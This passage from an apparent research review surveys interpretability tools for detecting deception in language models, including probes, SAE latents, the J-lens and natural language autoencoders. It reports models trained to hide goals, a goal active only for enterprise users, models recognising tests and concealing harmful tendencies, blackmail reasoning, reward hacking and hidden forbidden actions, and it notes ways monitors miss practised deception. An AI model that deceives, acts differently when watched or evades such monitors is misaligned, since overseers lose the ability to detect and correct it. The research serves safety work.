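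They then used examples from each test set to pick a small subset of the 100 directions, and retrained the probe on role-play using only those. With about 14 directions, the score on underperformance rose to 0.832. The directions that the original probe had relied on most did not transfer, and seemed to represent surface features of the role-play data.

Natarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by varying the training instructions. Averaged over ten datasets, the default probe scored 0.689 and the best single replacement scored 0.721. Choosing the best instructions separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but making that choice requires the test labels. On one set of lies told under pressure, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with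 a kind of deception that nobody has anticipated.

### The same denial, true and false

The hardest case is the fourth row of the table above, where the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on instructed pairs and tested them on these denials in Llama 3.3 70B. Their AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

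This is weaker evidence than it looks that such lies can be detected only from the middle layers. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies were not, so a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues also tested 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and the directions' scores typically ranged up to 0.926. The probe flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

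Comparing only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer" removes the effect of wording. On these 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, while the upper end of the range for random directions was 0.733. Some signal remained, but it was much weaker than the original AUROC suggested.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without using any lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same scripted denials as the model's reply. The direction is the difference between the average activations,

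$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{knows}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cannot know}}$$

so it can't depend on the words of the reply. It scored 0.793 on the identical denials at layer 40. It also beat the random directions at 15 of the 16 depths tested, which ran from a quarter of the way through the model to the end. The signal is therefore not specific to the middle layers, at least in Llama.

The lies and honest denials still followed different questions, so part of the signal may come from the topic. The direction also worked in a Mistral model (0.840), but it barely worked in a Qwen model (0.602, with random directions reaching 0.584). It failed in a Gemma model, though that test had only 34 lies.

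### Models trained to lie

Most of these lies come from prompts. A model that learned during training to hide a goal is closer to what people worry about, but researchers first have to show that it is lying. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to say it automatically.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One believed that the user was female and used feminine word forms when translating the user's text into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models, the medians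 fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this is partly because the researchers had kept only beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and larger probes. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement contradicting something the model had good reason to believe, and used 152,980 of them for training. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and six layers, spread from 30% to 90% depth. They tested it on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed in mathematics.

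In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one of them actually had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is strong evidence that some deception can be detected from activations even when it isn't apparent in the text. The test provides little evidence about how detection varies with depth, because the probe combines layers from a range the researchers chose in advance.

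Detecting deception didn't always require activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, slightly above the large probe's 0.908.

One of the eight models had learned to recommend a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in that setting, but only 2% of the same kind of denial when the instructions described a free-tier user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the second setting. If so, testing a model before release could miss a goal that becomes active only in deployment.

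### SAE latents labelled "deception"

Training a probe to detect lies requires labelled examples of lies, whereas SAE latents are learned without them. Some latents, including some in Claude 3 Sonnet, have descriptions that mention deception. Researchers have tested whether such latents can detect lies and whether changing them prevents lying.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) selected 1,598 latents whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit", and trained a classifier on them. It caught most lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the classifier works on other data. The classifier could also succeed if most of the descriptions were wrong, because it had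 1,598 latents to draw on.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the latents that changed most between instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. One at layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one at layer 32 almost only under deceptive ones. The clean separation is unsurprising because the researchers picked the latents for this difference. The latents may also respond to the instruction itself, which is in the prompt, rather than to the decision to lie.

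Controlling lies with these latents has been less successful. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it had a reason to lie about its faction. The researchers strengthened and weakened deception latents, including one labelled as tactical deception and misdirection, but the model kept lying. The labels may be wrong, or the SAE may have missed the mechanism. A latent could also track lies accurately without causing them, in which case it would still be useful for monitoring.

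Moustafa and colleagues compared SAE latents with ordinary activations at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, about two thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over the four kinds of lie, probes on the activations scored 0.50 and probes on the latents scored 0.48, so neither was useful. Their ceilings were both about 0.77. The SAE had therefore kept nearly all the information that a probe could use, but putting it into latents didn't make the right direction easier to find.

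### Harmful intent at layer 20

The most influential comparison of SAEs and probes, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), is about detecting users with harmful intentions rather than detecting deception. The team, at Google DeepMind, had put a lot of work into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, a probe on a few SAE latents should avoid fitting accidental patterns in the training data and transfer better than an ordinary probe.

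They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which is halfway through the model and gave the most reliable results. The training set had 4,046 harmful and harmless requests, some with a jailbreak, which is text added to get around the model's safeguards. The 3,850 test requests came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some looked harmful, but the user wanted only something harmless, such as a list of synonyms.

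The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new requests. The best single latent did worse. A probe on five or more latents nearly matched the ordinary probe on familiar data but transferred less well, although the researchers had predicted it would transfer better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Ordinary probes also did slightly worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the real activation, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

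The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Early on, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless training data contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before making the comparison. Removing them helped the ordinary probe too.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test provides little evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every latent understandable and nothing missing, might not produce probes that transfer better. He thinks the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide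 which ones a classifier may use.

A member of the team replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that the team had changed its mind because of several disappointing results, not just this one. Both points seem only partly right to me, because the experiment can't distinguish a concept the SAEs missed from one the model never represented as a single feature.

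Yoo and Skapars have since run a test close to the one Marks proposed, using directions of greatest variation instead of SAE latents. A language model read examples from the two ends of each direction, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to hold in other settings. Keeping only the 19 best-rated directions, without using any test data, raised the AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881. On deliberate underperformance, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Understanding what a direction represents can improve a detector, but it has not done so reliably so far.

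Results for single neurons are similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Choosing neurons this way requires no labels, which is an advantage for detecting deception because nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a capable model schemed against its developers.

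### Reading "leverage" before the answer

The J-lens doesn't need examples of lies either. An auditor can search its readings for words that don't fit the model's visible behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits of this kind. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail someone, words such as "leverage" appeared in the readings before the model answered. Other readings suggested manipulation or panic that was not mentioned in the output.

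The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. One had learned to get high scores from the flawed systems that grade models during training, and its readings included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readings included "secretly" and "trick".

These readings are suggestive, but someone who already knows what the model does will recognise them most easily. "Leverage" could describe the situation rather than the model's intention, because anyone reading a story with compromising information may think of blackmail.

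A further experiment tested whether a representation affected behaviour. During some evaluations, the model represented words such as "fake" and "fictional" internally, which suggests that it had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had otherwise concealed. A model can therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested, and a monitor that reads only the output would miss this.

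The researchers caution that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the representations that the J-lens reads. For example, Claude keeps track of line lengths without the numbers appearing in the readings. A model that had deceived people in the same way many times during training might deceive them just as automatically, so a reading that shows no sign of deception isn't good evidence of honesty.

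Better versions of the lens may reduce other kinds of blank reading. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens's average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also uses a technique from the R-lens, a variant that aims to make readings from early layers more accurate. The J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. But it is still a single linear map at each layer, and it doesn't address practised misbehaviour.

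### Turning activations into sentences

The J-lens gives only separate words, so "secretly" and "user" could mean that the model is deceiving the user or that it suspects the user of deceiving someone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

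A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ and writes a text. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to recover the activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} = \mathrm{AV}(h) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h} = \mathrm{AR}(\text{text})$$

Training reduces the difference between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Because the text consists of separate words, gradients from the error can't pass back through it to the verbaliser in the usual way. The verbaliser is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards texts that lead to a better reconstruction. The compressed form is itself a description, whereas an SAE's latents have to be labelled later.

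A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. Training does not reward the text for being understandable or faithful. Suppose a text describes the user as "a nurse who is lying about her age". The reconstructor might use "nurse" and ignore the rest, so the claim about lying could be invented without raising the reconstruction error. The model that writes the text and the reconstructor could also develop a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings.

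The researchers therefore tested whether the descriptions contained facts that a reader could infer from the context, such as the user's gender or occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. For individual cases, they checked whether the descriptions agreed with the results of other interpretability methods and of changing the prompt.

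They also used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, agents with access to these descriptions did better than those with other tools, and could sometimes find the problem even without the model's training data. Such a benchmark is probably the most useful kind of check because the auditor has to find the answer without knowing it in advance, although researchers still planted the problems.

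### Anthropic's change of priorities

Results like these have changed what interpretability teams work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

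One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that developers increasingly need to investigate real incidents, such as when models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

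The other reason is that, according to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
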